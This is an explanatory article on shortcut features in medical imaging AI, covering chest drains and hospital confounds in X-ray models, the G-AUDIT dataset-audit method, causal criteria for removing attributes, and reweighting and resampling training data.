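# Removing shortcut features from medical AI: from dataset audit to retraining, and what it does for robustness

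## What shortcut features are and why removing them might help

Developers train a diagnostic AI model by collecting images or records, labelling each one, for example as "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", and adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels. This procedure does not specify which parts of an image are signs of the disease. A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so it may not predict the label in other data.

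The best-known example of a shortcut feature is the chest drain. In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore come from patients who already have a drain, and a model can score well by detecting the drain. Such a model would be least reliable on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

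### The evidence on chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration of the problem. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network for reading chest X-rays, built on 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumothoraces without a drain were common among the cases it had missed. The radiologist then marked which test images contained drains, so that the team could score the network separately on images with and without them.

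The network's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on the easier cases.

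Part of that gap may have nothing to do with drains. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, offer a way to separate the two explanations, because they also recorded tubes in patients who had no pneumothorax. For both of the algorithms they analysed in most detail, and at every size of pneumothorax, AUROC fell as the share of negative images with a tube rose. A tube in a healthy patient's image does not make another patient's pneumothorax any fainter, so the fall points to the tube itself. (Patients with tubes may have images that are harder to read for other reasons, so the separation is not perfect.)

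The finding has held up in other data. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models on CheXpert, a different public collection of chest X-rays, and measured an AUROC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. The problem also persists in newer model designs. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports, and five did better on images with drains.

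Not every result shows a large gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) re-examined one of those six models with a newly trained final layer, which scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. But they scored the two groups separately. Every patient within a group has the same drain status, so the drain cannot help the model rank them, and a small gap is weak evidence that the model ignores drains. The automatic labelling had also missed drains in three of the five images they inspected by eye. Stronger evidence that a model can avoid this failure, at least on one test set, comes from Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, who reported an AUROC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax from a more comprehensively trained network, with no meaningful loss in any subgroup they examined.

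### How a model comes to use the drain

The presence of a drain is an *attribute*, meaning a recorded property of a sample other than its label. So are site, scanner, year and age. An attribute can become a shortcut when it is correlated with the label in the training data and the model can detect it in the input.

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data, with no correction for shortcuts. A typical network has two parts. The *encoder* turns the image into a set of numbers called features, and a final layer weighs those features to produce the prediction. The encoder may pick up both the collapsed lung and the drain, and the weights in the final layer then determine how much each affects the prediction. Only some corrections for shortcuts alter the encoder.

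*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why a model might learn to rely on the drain even though the lung is also in the picture. The training task supplies labels but doesn't specify which features should justify them. Models also tend to pick up whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy. A drain is distinct, while a small pneumothorax can be a faint line at the edge of the lung.

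### A worked example

Suppose a model is trained on 400 X-rays from one hospital, half of them with pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 150 of the 200 positives (75%) and 50 of the 200 negatives (25%). A rule that predicts pneumothorax only when there is a drain is right for the 150 positives with a drain and the 150 negatives without one, or 75% of the images. These 300 are the *aligned* cases, in which the shortcut predicts the right label. The other 100, positives without a drain and negatives with one, are the *misaligned* cases.

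Changing which patients have a drain, without changing the disease, changes how often the rule is right. In a *balanced test set*, the shortcut and the label are unrelated, so drains are equally common in positives and negatives and the rule is right half the time. In an *inverted test set*, the relation is the reverse of that in training. In this example, 25% of positives and 75% of negatives have a drain, so the rule is right 25% of the time.

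A second rule that uses only the lung can illustrate what removing the shortcut would do. We assume it is right 70% of the time everywhere, a figure chosen to make the trade-off clear.

| Test set | Positives with a drain | Negatives with a drain | Drain rule correct | Lung rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 75% | 25% | 75% | 70% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Inverted | 25% | 75% | 25% | 70% |

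If the two cues are otherwise independent, they disagree on 40% of the training images. The drain gives the correct label in 22.5% of all images and the lung in 17.5%, so a model trained only to minimise errors at this hospital should rely on the drain. Removing the drain lowers the model's accuracy there by five percentage points, but raises it by 20 points on the balanced set and 45 on the inverted one.

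If a rule based on the lungs alone were right 90% of the time, also checking for a drain would not improve a yes-or-no decision. But the evidence in real images varies in strength, so a drain can still change the decision when the lung evidence is unclear. In these data, a drain triples the odds of pneumothorax and its absence cuts them to a third. Two patients with identical lungs would therefore get odds that differ ninefold if only one had a drain.

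Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran almost exactly this set-up on real X-rays from CheXpert, with the same 75% proportions. A network with standard training reached an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on misaligned ones. A score that far below 0.5 means the network usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one. The exact values are rough because the test sample had only 100 images and a second model supplied many of the drain labels, but neither problem could plausibly produce a gap that large.

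In the same study, Kina and Petersen tested two medical foundation models, which are large networks that other developers had trained on broad collections of images. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. The gap narrowed but remained, at 0.893 against 0.568 for one model and 0.898 against 0.642 for the other.

The choice of test set can determine whether anyone notices a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained a network to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. In 95% of their training images, effusion went with one sex and its absence with the other. The network's AUROC was 0.79 on both the dataset's ordinary test set and a balanced one, so it looked mediocre but stable. Its AUROC was only 0.46 on an inverted set, where the link between sex and effusion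 was reversed.

### When the hospital itself predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a shortcut that is much harder for a radiologist to see than a drain, namely which hospital an X-ray came from. They pooled chest X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten of the negative images came from the NIH. Ranking every image by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

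Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. Some clues were obvious, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

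The pneumonia model trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool. Within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital couldn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Models trained on just one hospital's data scored 0.802 on Mount Sinai's own patients and 0.750 on the NIH's. Pooling barely changed how well the model separated sick from healthy patients within either hospital, so the higher pooled score came mostly from telling the hospitals apart.

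Zech and colleagues also used an *external test set*, meaning data from a hospital or source that contributed nothing to training or model selection. Their set came from Indiana University's patient network, and the pooled model scored 0.815 on it. Nobody arranges the relation between shortcut and label in an external test set, as is done in balanced and inverted ones, so that relation may be weaker than in the training data, absent, or the same.

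### What removal should change, and what it cannot

Researchers who remove a shortcut expect the model to lose some accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data and gain some elsewhere. Zech and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They drew training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Removing the imbalance therefore lowered the score by 0.16 at the training hospitals and raised it by 0.09 in Indiana.

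The result on the home data is solid. The result on the outside data is less so, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Still, all four unbalanced groups did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

Removing a shortcut lowers performance on a test set from the same source as the training data only if that test set also contains the shortcut. When Müller and Berens broke the link between sex and effusion by resampling their training images, AUROC on the ordinary test set rose from 0.79 to 0.88. That test set did not share the extreme imbalance of the training data, so the model lost little by relying less on sex.

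Second, the gain from removing a shortcut depends on whether its relation to the disease is different at the new site. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise from how someone collected the data. The hospital shortcut comes mainly from data collection, and it no longer holds at a third hospital. Drains, however, are associated with pneumothorax wherever doctors use them. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested their CheXpert models on the NIH images, AUROC was still 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, so the models were still using the shortcut. Such a model can pass an external test and then fail in an emergency department, even in the hospital that supplied its training data, because patients arrive there without drains.

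Shortcuts are not the only reason that models fail at new sites. Another is a change in image appearance. Scanners, exposure settings and image processing differ between hospitals, so the same disease can look different to the encoder. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used the same mix of cases with and without drains in both of their main test sets, yet AUROC fell from 0.81 on CheXpert to 0.74 on the NIH images, so a change in how common drains were cannot explain the fall. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that subtle differences in acquisition can lower performance without setting off the usual checks for abnormal images.

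Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital because the images are labelled differently. At Mount Sinai, software labelled an image positive if the radiologist's report explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the NIH or Indiana data. A model could read images from two hospitals equally well and still score lower at the second because the definition of a positive case had changed. Erasing drains or hospital markers from the images doesn't fix either cause. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore not enough to show that a shortcut is to blame, and comparing aligned with misaligned cases is a more direct check.

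Developers start with a dataset audit, which ranks attributes by their risk of becoming shortcuts, and decide which flagged attributes should not influence the diagnosis. They then change the data or the training method, retrain the model, and test it on balanced, inverted and external data. After that they audit again, because a model that has lost one shortcut may learn another. If the metal tokens in the NIH images had been covered, for example, a model could still have identified the hospital from most of the rest of each image.

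## Reading an audit and deciding what to remove

A dataset audit needs only the images or records, their labels, and any attributes recorded for each sample, so researchers can run it before training a diagnostic model. The audit's ranking of attributes is not enough to decide which ones to remove, because a high-ranking attribute may be either an accident of data collection or a real risk factor for the disease.

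### How G-AUDIT ranks attributes

G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing) is an audit method that gives each attribute two scores, one for its link with the label and one for how easily a model can detect it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed it. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) extended it to text and tables.

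*Utility* is how much knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y|A), where Y is the label and A is the attribute. H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or how uncertain the diagnosis is before anyone knows anything about the patient. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

In the earlier example of 400 X-rays, half the patients had a pneumothorax, so the initial uncertainty was 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a drain shifts the odds from 50:50 to 75:25 for or against pneumothorax, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits. The utility of the drain is therefore 0.19. It would be zero in the balanced test set, but 0.19 again in the inverted one, where the association is equally strong but reversed. Two hospitals can therefore have the same utility score for an attribute even if its relation to the disease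 is reversed between them.

Attributes with many categories tend to look informative by chance. Drenkow and colleagues correct for this and rescale the result so that 0 means the attribute is no more informative about the label than expected by chance, and 1 means it determines the label.

*Detectability* is how well a model can predict the attribute from the input. To measure it, the auditors split the dataset into parts, called folds. For each fold, they train a surrogate model on the other folds to predict only the attribute, then apply it to the fold they left out. Each sample therefore gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The auditors then calculate detectability as the mutual information between the predicted and true values of the attribute.

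### When to condition on the label

A surrogate can score well on an attribute that is not visible in the images. Suppose someone painted over every drain in the 400 X-rays. A surrogate that detected collapsed lungs perfectly could still predict "drain" for patients with collapsed lungs and "no drain" for the healthy ones, and be right 75% of the time.

Pavlak and colleagues showed that networks can appear to detect an artefact that does not exist. They left a set of skin images unchanged and gave each one a made-up artefact label correlated with malignancy. When the correlation was strong enough, networks predicted the label well above chance because they had learned to recognise malignant lesions.

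The remedy is to condition on the label by measuring detectability separately among patients with the same diagnosis. Within the pneumothorax group, recognising a pneumothorax no longer helps to predict the drain. G-AUDIT conditions on the label by training a separate surrogate for each of its values. In Pavlak and colleagues' test, the conditioned measure for the imaginary artefact was indistinguishable from zero. Conditioning also caused little loss of sensitivity to real artefacts. When they added random noise to some images, the measure stayed near its maximum at noise levels too faint for people to see, and reached zero only when an unconditioned surrogate was also close to guessing.

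Conditioning is right when the disease shapes the input, as it does in most medical images. It can mislead when the input helps to bring about the outcome, as when an intensive-care record describes conditions that may lead to death. In an example from Drenkow and colleagues, patients die from either trauma or disease. Among those who died, patients without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in patients overall. Looking only at the dead would therefore make wounds seem predictable from signs of disease. For such tasks, G-AUDIT measures detectability without conditioning.

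### The results for skin images

Drenkow and colleagues audited the training set of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
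| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width combine the highest utility with the highest detectability, so they are the main candidates for shortcuts. None has an obvious connection with cancer, so they most likely stand in for the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the surrogates could still recover the original height, so the images must carry other traces of where they came from. A developer acting on this result should look for the camera or clinic behind the three attributes.

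Detectability is a stricter scale than accuracy. The surrogate for sex had an F1 score of 0.736, which is close to accuracy when the two groups are similar in size. That corresponds to a detectability of only 0.168, because random guessing is right half the time.

Skin colour is moderately detectable but has no utility, so a model would gain nothing on this task by using it as a shortcut. The model could still be less accurate on dark skin, for instance if the dataset contains few examples of it, and neither score measures that. The ranking also depends on the dataset. When Pavlak and colleagues audited HAM10000, a smaller collection of skin images from two sites, they ranked the data source as the greatest concern and skin colour second, ahead of rulers and ink markings.

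### How much a shortcut could cost

A utility of 0.052 is hard to interpret without knowing how much a model could lose by relying on such an attribute. Drenkow and colleagues estimate this with an artificial attribute that any network can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They start with a watermark on every malignant image and no benign one, then weaken the link by adding or removing the watermark in a random share of the images. For each strength of the link, they train a model and test it twice. The first test set has the watermark distributed as in training. The second, an extreme inverted test set, has it only on benign images, so the shortcut always indicates the wrong diagnosis.

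When utility matched that of the highest-ranked ISIC attributes, the gap between the two tests was about 0.2 AUROC, a large loss from a weak association. If a two-valued attribute and the label both split the images evenly, a utility of 0.052 means that the attribute alone would predict the label correctly only about 63% of the time.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and Drenkow and colleagues call it an approximate upper bound. Real attributes are rarely as easy to detect as a watermark, and an association is unlikely to reverse completely at any hospital. The bound applies to one attribute at a time, so several related attributes could do more damage together.

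Pavlak and colleagues also found direct evidence that the two scores predict harm. They planted different artefacts in skin images, varied how strongly the artefacts were linked to malignancy, and measured how far AUROC fell when the link was at its worst. Artefacts with higher utility caused larger falls, and among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones reduced AUROC more. The audit missed 4 of 36 combinations, all involving light image compression that had almost no effect on the diagnostic models.

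### Text and intensive-care records

The same method gave less obvious results outside imaging, when Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 passages from medical records labelled for whether the wording stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relies on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

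In 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing temperature appears in the table as a placeholder value, which any model can detect. Ventilator use and drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable. In the worst-case test, AUROC again fell by up to about 0.2.

### What an audit leaves open

An audit covers only the attributes that someone recorded. Pavlak and colleagues could rank rulers in HAM10000 because other researchers had already marked which images contained one. Some useful attributes are easy to overlook because they are in the files rather than the patient data. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examines how image geometry and batch can reveal the label in public mammography datasets, and proposes a check for developers to run before training. Three datasets failed at least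 one control for which failure is a reason to stop.

The second limit is that a risk in the data may not cause a fault in the model. A network can encode information about an attribute without using it for diagnosis. Checking whether the network uses the attribute requires a trained model and a different kind of test.

### Testing whether a model uses the attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave a chest X-ray network two final layers, one to predict the disease and one to predict the patient's age. They adjusted how the age layer influenced the encoder during training, which made the encoder hold more or less information about age. They trained 125 versions this way and measured how strongly each one's error rates varied with age. If the versions that hold more information about age also have more unequal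 error rates across ages, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

For pleural effusion, the correlation between the two was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when Brown and colleagues selected training images so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without. When they matched the ages instead, there was no significant correlation.

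Among networks that could predict age equally well, those trained on the age-matched data had error rates that varied by about 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the skewed data. The amount of age information in the encoder is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model misuses it.

A strong correlation between an attribute and a diagnosis doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut either. Acne patients in a skin dataset were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model was much worse at detecting acne in older people, but changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on that disparity. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause, and suggest alternatives such as acne looking different in older skin. The acne correlation was 0.18 and the effusion correlation was only slightly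 higher, so the two cases are more alike than they seem. The test detects only shortcuts that make errors unequal between groups, and it requires the attribute to be recorded.

### Masking the relevant region

Auditors who know where a disease should be visible can also hide that region and train a network on the rest of the image, which requires no recorded attribute. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with the lungs in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public Spanish dataset. Even with a rectangle hiding the lungs and much of the surrounding area, AUROC was at least 0.74 for each of the five conditions. A simple model that used only the patient's sex, year of birth and the X-ray view scored between 0.60 and 0.77.

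A radiology resident then looked at a sample of the masked images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only two of the 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. The networks were evidently using information that a clinician would not recognise as a sign of disease.

This shows that the rest of the image predicts the label, but not that a model given the whole image would rely on it. To test this, Sourget and colleagues took networks trained on complete X-rays and ran them on partly masked ones. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. That is strong evidence that they rely on the area outside the lungs, though some of this reliance may be legitimate, since an effusion can extend beyond the outline of the lung. The networks may also have done worse on tightly cropped lungs because those images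 look unlike any in the training data.

Masking can also give false reassurance, because hiding only the area outside the relevant region leaves any shortcut inside it intact. In photographs of the retina, the team hid the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of glaucoma, and AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.58. Networks given only the disc scored 0.78. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones alone, AUROC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

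### Combining several detectors

Running many checks and counting how often they agree can be an unreliable way to make up for the blind spots of each one, because some checks report shortcuts that don't exist. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package with more than 20 detection methods and compare 13 of them on the features that encoders produce. They first tested most of the 13 on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three methods reported one every time.

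Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree removed these false alarms. On real chest X-rays from CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected sex in the features of seven encoders. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to 3 to 5 out of 10. Agreement was even lower on a second dataset.

The methods fail in different ways, so their disagreements can be informative. Simple linear predictors recovered sex from the features but missed race, which several other methods detected. A developer who relied on linear predictors alone could wrongly conclude that the encoder held no information about race. But as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge, even full agreement among the methods would show only that the information is present, not that a diagnosis depends on it. Developers should run every detector on data with no shortcut before trusting what it finds.

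### Finding shortcuts that nobody recorded

If nobody has recorded an attribute, auditors usually start with the model's mistakes. Slice discovery methods group images by the model's errors or by similarities in its features to find groups on which it does unusually badly. A person then examines each group to work out what its images have in common. The radiologist who found that a network was missing pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains did much the same by hand.

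These methods identify which images a model fails on but not which part of the image is responsible. To find that part, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the image regions that influence three models: the diagnostic model under examination, a model that predicts the attribute, and a diagnostic model trained on roughly balanced data. If the first two emphasise the same regions, even after allowing for what the third emphasises, those regions probably contain the shortcut.

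Achara and colleagues do this for each image separately and then group images with similar patterns, because one attribute can affect different images in different places and an average over the whole dataset would hide those differences. The method requires a known attribute, so it complements slice discovery but cannot replace it. Once someone has recognised an unrecorded feature, they can label it in the images and audit it like any other.

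### Where the association comes from

None of these tests can determine whether a model *should* use an attribute. The utility of 0.19 for drains would be the same if the attribute were "over 60" and the disease became more common with age. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, that the data alone cannot settle this, because different causes can produce identical statistics. Deciding requires a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

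Their rule of thumb is to imagine the setting in which the model will work and ask whether each arrow would still be there. The model should normally be free to use the associations that would remain, and should ignore the rest. They also recommend asking whether a biological mechanism explains an association and whether a medical ethicist would accept its use.

In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, discusses a dataset that combined images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The two clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often placed a ruler beside the lesion. The ruler is a selection artefact, and its diagram is *malignant lesion → cancer clinic → ruler*. The arrow from clinic to ruler disappears when someone photographs a mole with a phone, so the model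 should ignore the ruler. This is less clear if dermatologists use a ruler only when a lesion looks worrying, because the ruler then partly reflects their expert judgement.

**Drains as a consequence of diagnosis.** Doctors insert a chest drain after they diagnose a pneumothorax (*pneumothorax → diagnosis → drain*). This link between pneumothorax and drains exists at any hospital that treats the condition, but undiagnosed patients don't yet have a drain for it. Whether to remove the drain as a feature therefore depends more on which patients the model will serve than on which hospital will use it.

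The intensive-care drugs are harder to classify. Doctors give them because a patient is very ill, so a record of their use is real evidence about the risk of death. A model that predicts after treatment has begun could reasonably use that record if the new hospital gives the drugs in similar circumstances.

**Age as a risk factor.** Jones and colleagues take the example of predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Age makes the disease more likely and also changes the appearance of the brain, so the diagram has one arrow from age to the disease and another from age to the scan. Both relationships will also hold at the next hospital, so forcing the model to ignore age would make it less accurate for no benefit. If the scan does not reveal age clearly, supplying age as an extra input may even be right. Pavlak and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they left age, sex and location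 on the body out of their ranking of concerns for skin images.

An attribute can also belong to more than one of these categories. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's, but a dataset would exaggerate its effect if researchers recruited patients from a memory clinic and healthy volunteers from a university. Removing age entirely would also discard its real link to the disease. Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could handle valid and invalid paths at once.

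### When the problem is not how common the disease is

In many of these examples, the disease is more common in one group than another. Jones and colleagues describe two other ways an attribute can become informative, and removing the attribute is a poor remedy for both.

In the first case, the disease looks different between groups. If one region refers patients for ultrasound early and another late, the same disease will look mild in the first region's scans and advanced in the second's. A model can then use traces of the scanner to predict which appearance is likely. Hiding those traces does not supply the missing examples of early disease from the second region. Jones and colleagues see no general solution except collecting better data. When the difference is biological, as with breast cancer in men and women, they recommend standard training.

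In the second, the labels follow different standards. Jones and colleagues imagine software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and works better in English than in Spanish. Any model trained on the results will learn to associate some scanners with unreliable labels. Testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the test labels are wrong in the same way. The solution is to relabel the data consistently.

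A dataset can have more than one of these problems, as the pooled pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH did. Balancing the number of cases between the two hospitals would make pneumonia equally common at both, but would not change Mount Sinai's looser definition of it.

### When removal helps and when it costs accuracy

Jones and Glocker (2025) turn the argument into a mathematical result in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They divide what is visible in an image into signs of the disease, X_Z, and traces of the attribute, X_A. Data are unbiased if the traces add no information about the label Y once the signs are known, which means P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

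They then define two properties one might want in a method that removes the attribute from a model's features. The method is *effective* if it removes information about the attribute that standard training would have kept. It is *harmless* if, on the test data, the remaining features predict the label as well as the whole image could.

The two goals conflict when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. An ideal model with standard training keeps the traces of the attribute only if they help to predict the label, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased. Removal can be harmless only if the traces do *not* help on the test data, which must then be unbiased. Both cannot be true of the same distribution. A developer who removes a shortcut and then sees no loss on test data just like the training data should suspect that the model was not using it,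 or that the method failed to remove it. (The proof assumes unlimited data and ideal training, so small real-world deviations are possible.)

In the earlier worked example, the lung rule was right 70% of the time, so removing the drain shortcut helps at any new hospital where the drain alone would be right less often than that. At a hospital where 72% of the positives and 28% of the negatives had drains, the drain alone would be right 72% of the time, so removing it would lower accuracy by two percentage points.

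The decision to remove an attribute should also depend on how easily a model can detect it. Jones and Glocker tested removal methods on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, using unbiased test data. When networks could easily identify a patient's group from the image, removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the other, but when they could not, it made accuracy substantially worse for both. A model can make little use of an attribute it can barely detect, so trying to remove it mostly damages other features.

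### Matching findings to fixes

The table below combines the audit scores with the likely cause of the association. Most of the fixes are easier to apply when the developer knows where the new data will come from.

| Finding | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High utility and detectability, created by how the data were collected | Ruler, camera, hospital | Rebalance the data or collect more; erase the feature if it occupies a small area; otherwise train the model to ignore it |
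| High utility and detectability, caused by an earlier diagnosis | Chest drain | Remove it if the model will serve undiagnosed patients, and add untreated cases |
| High utility, with a biological cause that will persist | Age in Alzheimer's disease | Keep it, and consider supplying it as an input |
| A real risk factor that the dataset exaggerates | Older patients, younger volunteers | Adjust the strength of the association to match the intended patients; do not erase it |
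| The disease looks different between sites because of referral or equipment | Early and late ultrasound referral | Collect comparable cases from each site |
| Different labelling standards | Loose and strict definitions of pneumonia | Relabel consistently before any other correction |
| High detectability, almost no utility | Skin colour in ISIC 2019 | Do not remove it; check accuracy in each group |
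| Some utility, low detectability | Age in ISIC 2019 | Give it low priority; removal may do more harm than good |
| Good performance with the relevant region hidden | PadChest without lungs | Find and label the feature responsible, then repeat the audit |

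## Rebalancing, matching and collecting data

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to change the mix of cases in the training data, either by adjusting how much each existing case counts or by collecting new ones. Both approaches leave the model's design unchanged, but they require a record of the attribute behind the shortcut.

### Resampling and reweighting

The 400 X-rays in the earlier example consist of 150 positives with a drain, 50 positives without one, 50 negatives with a drain and 150 negatives without one. *Undersampling* discards 100 random images from each of the two large groups, which leaves 50 images in each group. *Oversampling* keeps every image and uses those in the two small groups three times each. *Reweighting* also keeps every image but multiplies each one's contribution to the training error by a weight.

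For a case with label y and attribute a, the weight is

w(y,a) = P(y)P(a) / P(y,a)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if label and attribute were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the example, each combination would make up 25% of the images if drains and pneumothorax were unrelated. Positives with a drain actually make up 37.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.67. Positives without a drain make up 12.5%, so each gets a weight of 2. After weighting, each combination counts as 100 images, and the utility of the drain falls from 0.19 to zero. The proportions of sick patients and of patients with drains stay the same.

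Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that these weights work as intended under certain conditions, including that neither the attribute nor the disease causes the other, and that the signs of the disease can be fully recovered from the image. The best possible model for the weighted data then uses only those signs, and its average error stays the same at any site where only the link between attribute and disease has changed.

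The formula works well for one attribute with a few values. It is harder to apply to age in years, or to many attributes at once, because some combinations will contain almost nobody. For this reason, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses *permutation weighting* instead. This method randomly shuffles the labels in a copy of the dataset, so that they have no relation to the attributes, and trains a classifier to tell the original from the copy. Cases that look as if they came from the shuffled copy get larger weights.

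### What large weights cost

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 cases, half of them positive and half with the attribute, and 95% are aligned. Each aligned combination makes up 47.5% of the data, so its weight is 0.25/0.475, or 0.53. Each misaligned combination makes up 2.5% and gets a weight of 10. The 500 misaligned cases now have the same total weight as the 9,500 aligned ones, so anything unusual about those 500 patients strongly influences the model.

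The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much precision is lost through weighting. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and notes that severe selection bias reduces the effective sample size. Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, which gives an effective sample size of 1,900. A weighted average from these data is roughly as precise as an average from 1,900 unweighted cases.

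The same calculation for other degrees of alignment, again with 10,000 cases, shows how quickly the cost grows:

| Aligned cases | Weight, aligned | Weight, misaligned | Effective sample size | Cases left after undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 2 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 396 | 200 |
| 100% | 0.50 | undefined | none | 0 |

Effective sample size is only a rough guide for a neural network, which can still learn general visual features from all 10,000 images. But Makar and colleagues warn that reweighting alone gives unstable results, and they combine it with a change to the training method. Oversampling has a similar weakness, because at 95% alignment each misaligned image has to appear 19 times as often as an aligned one, and the network may memorise it.

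The last row has no misaligned cases, so the formula divides by zero. If every pneumothorax in the data has a drain, no weighting can teach a model what an untreated pneumothorax looks like. The only solution is to collect new data, and in practice the same is true when there are only a handful of misaligned cases.

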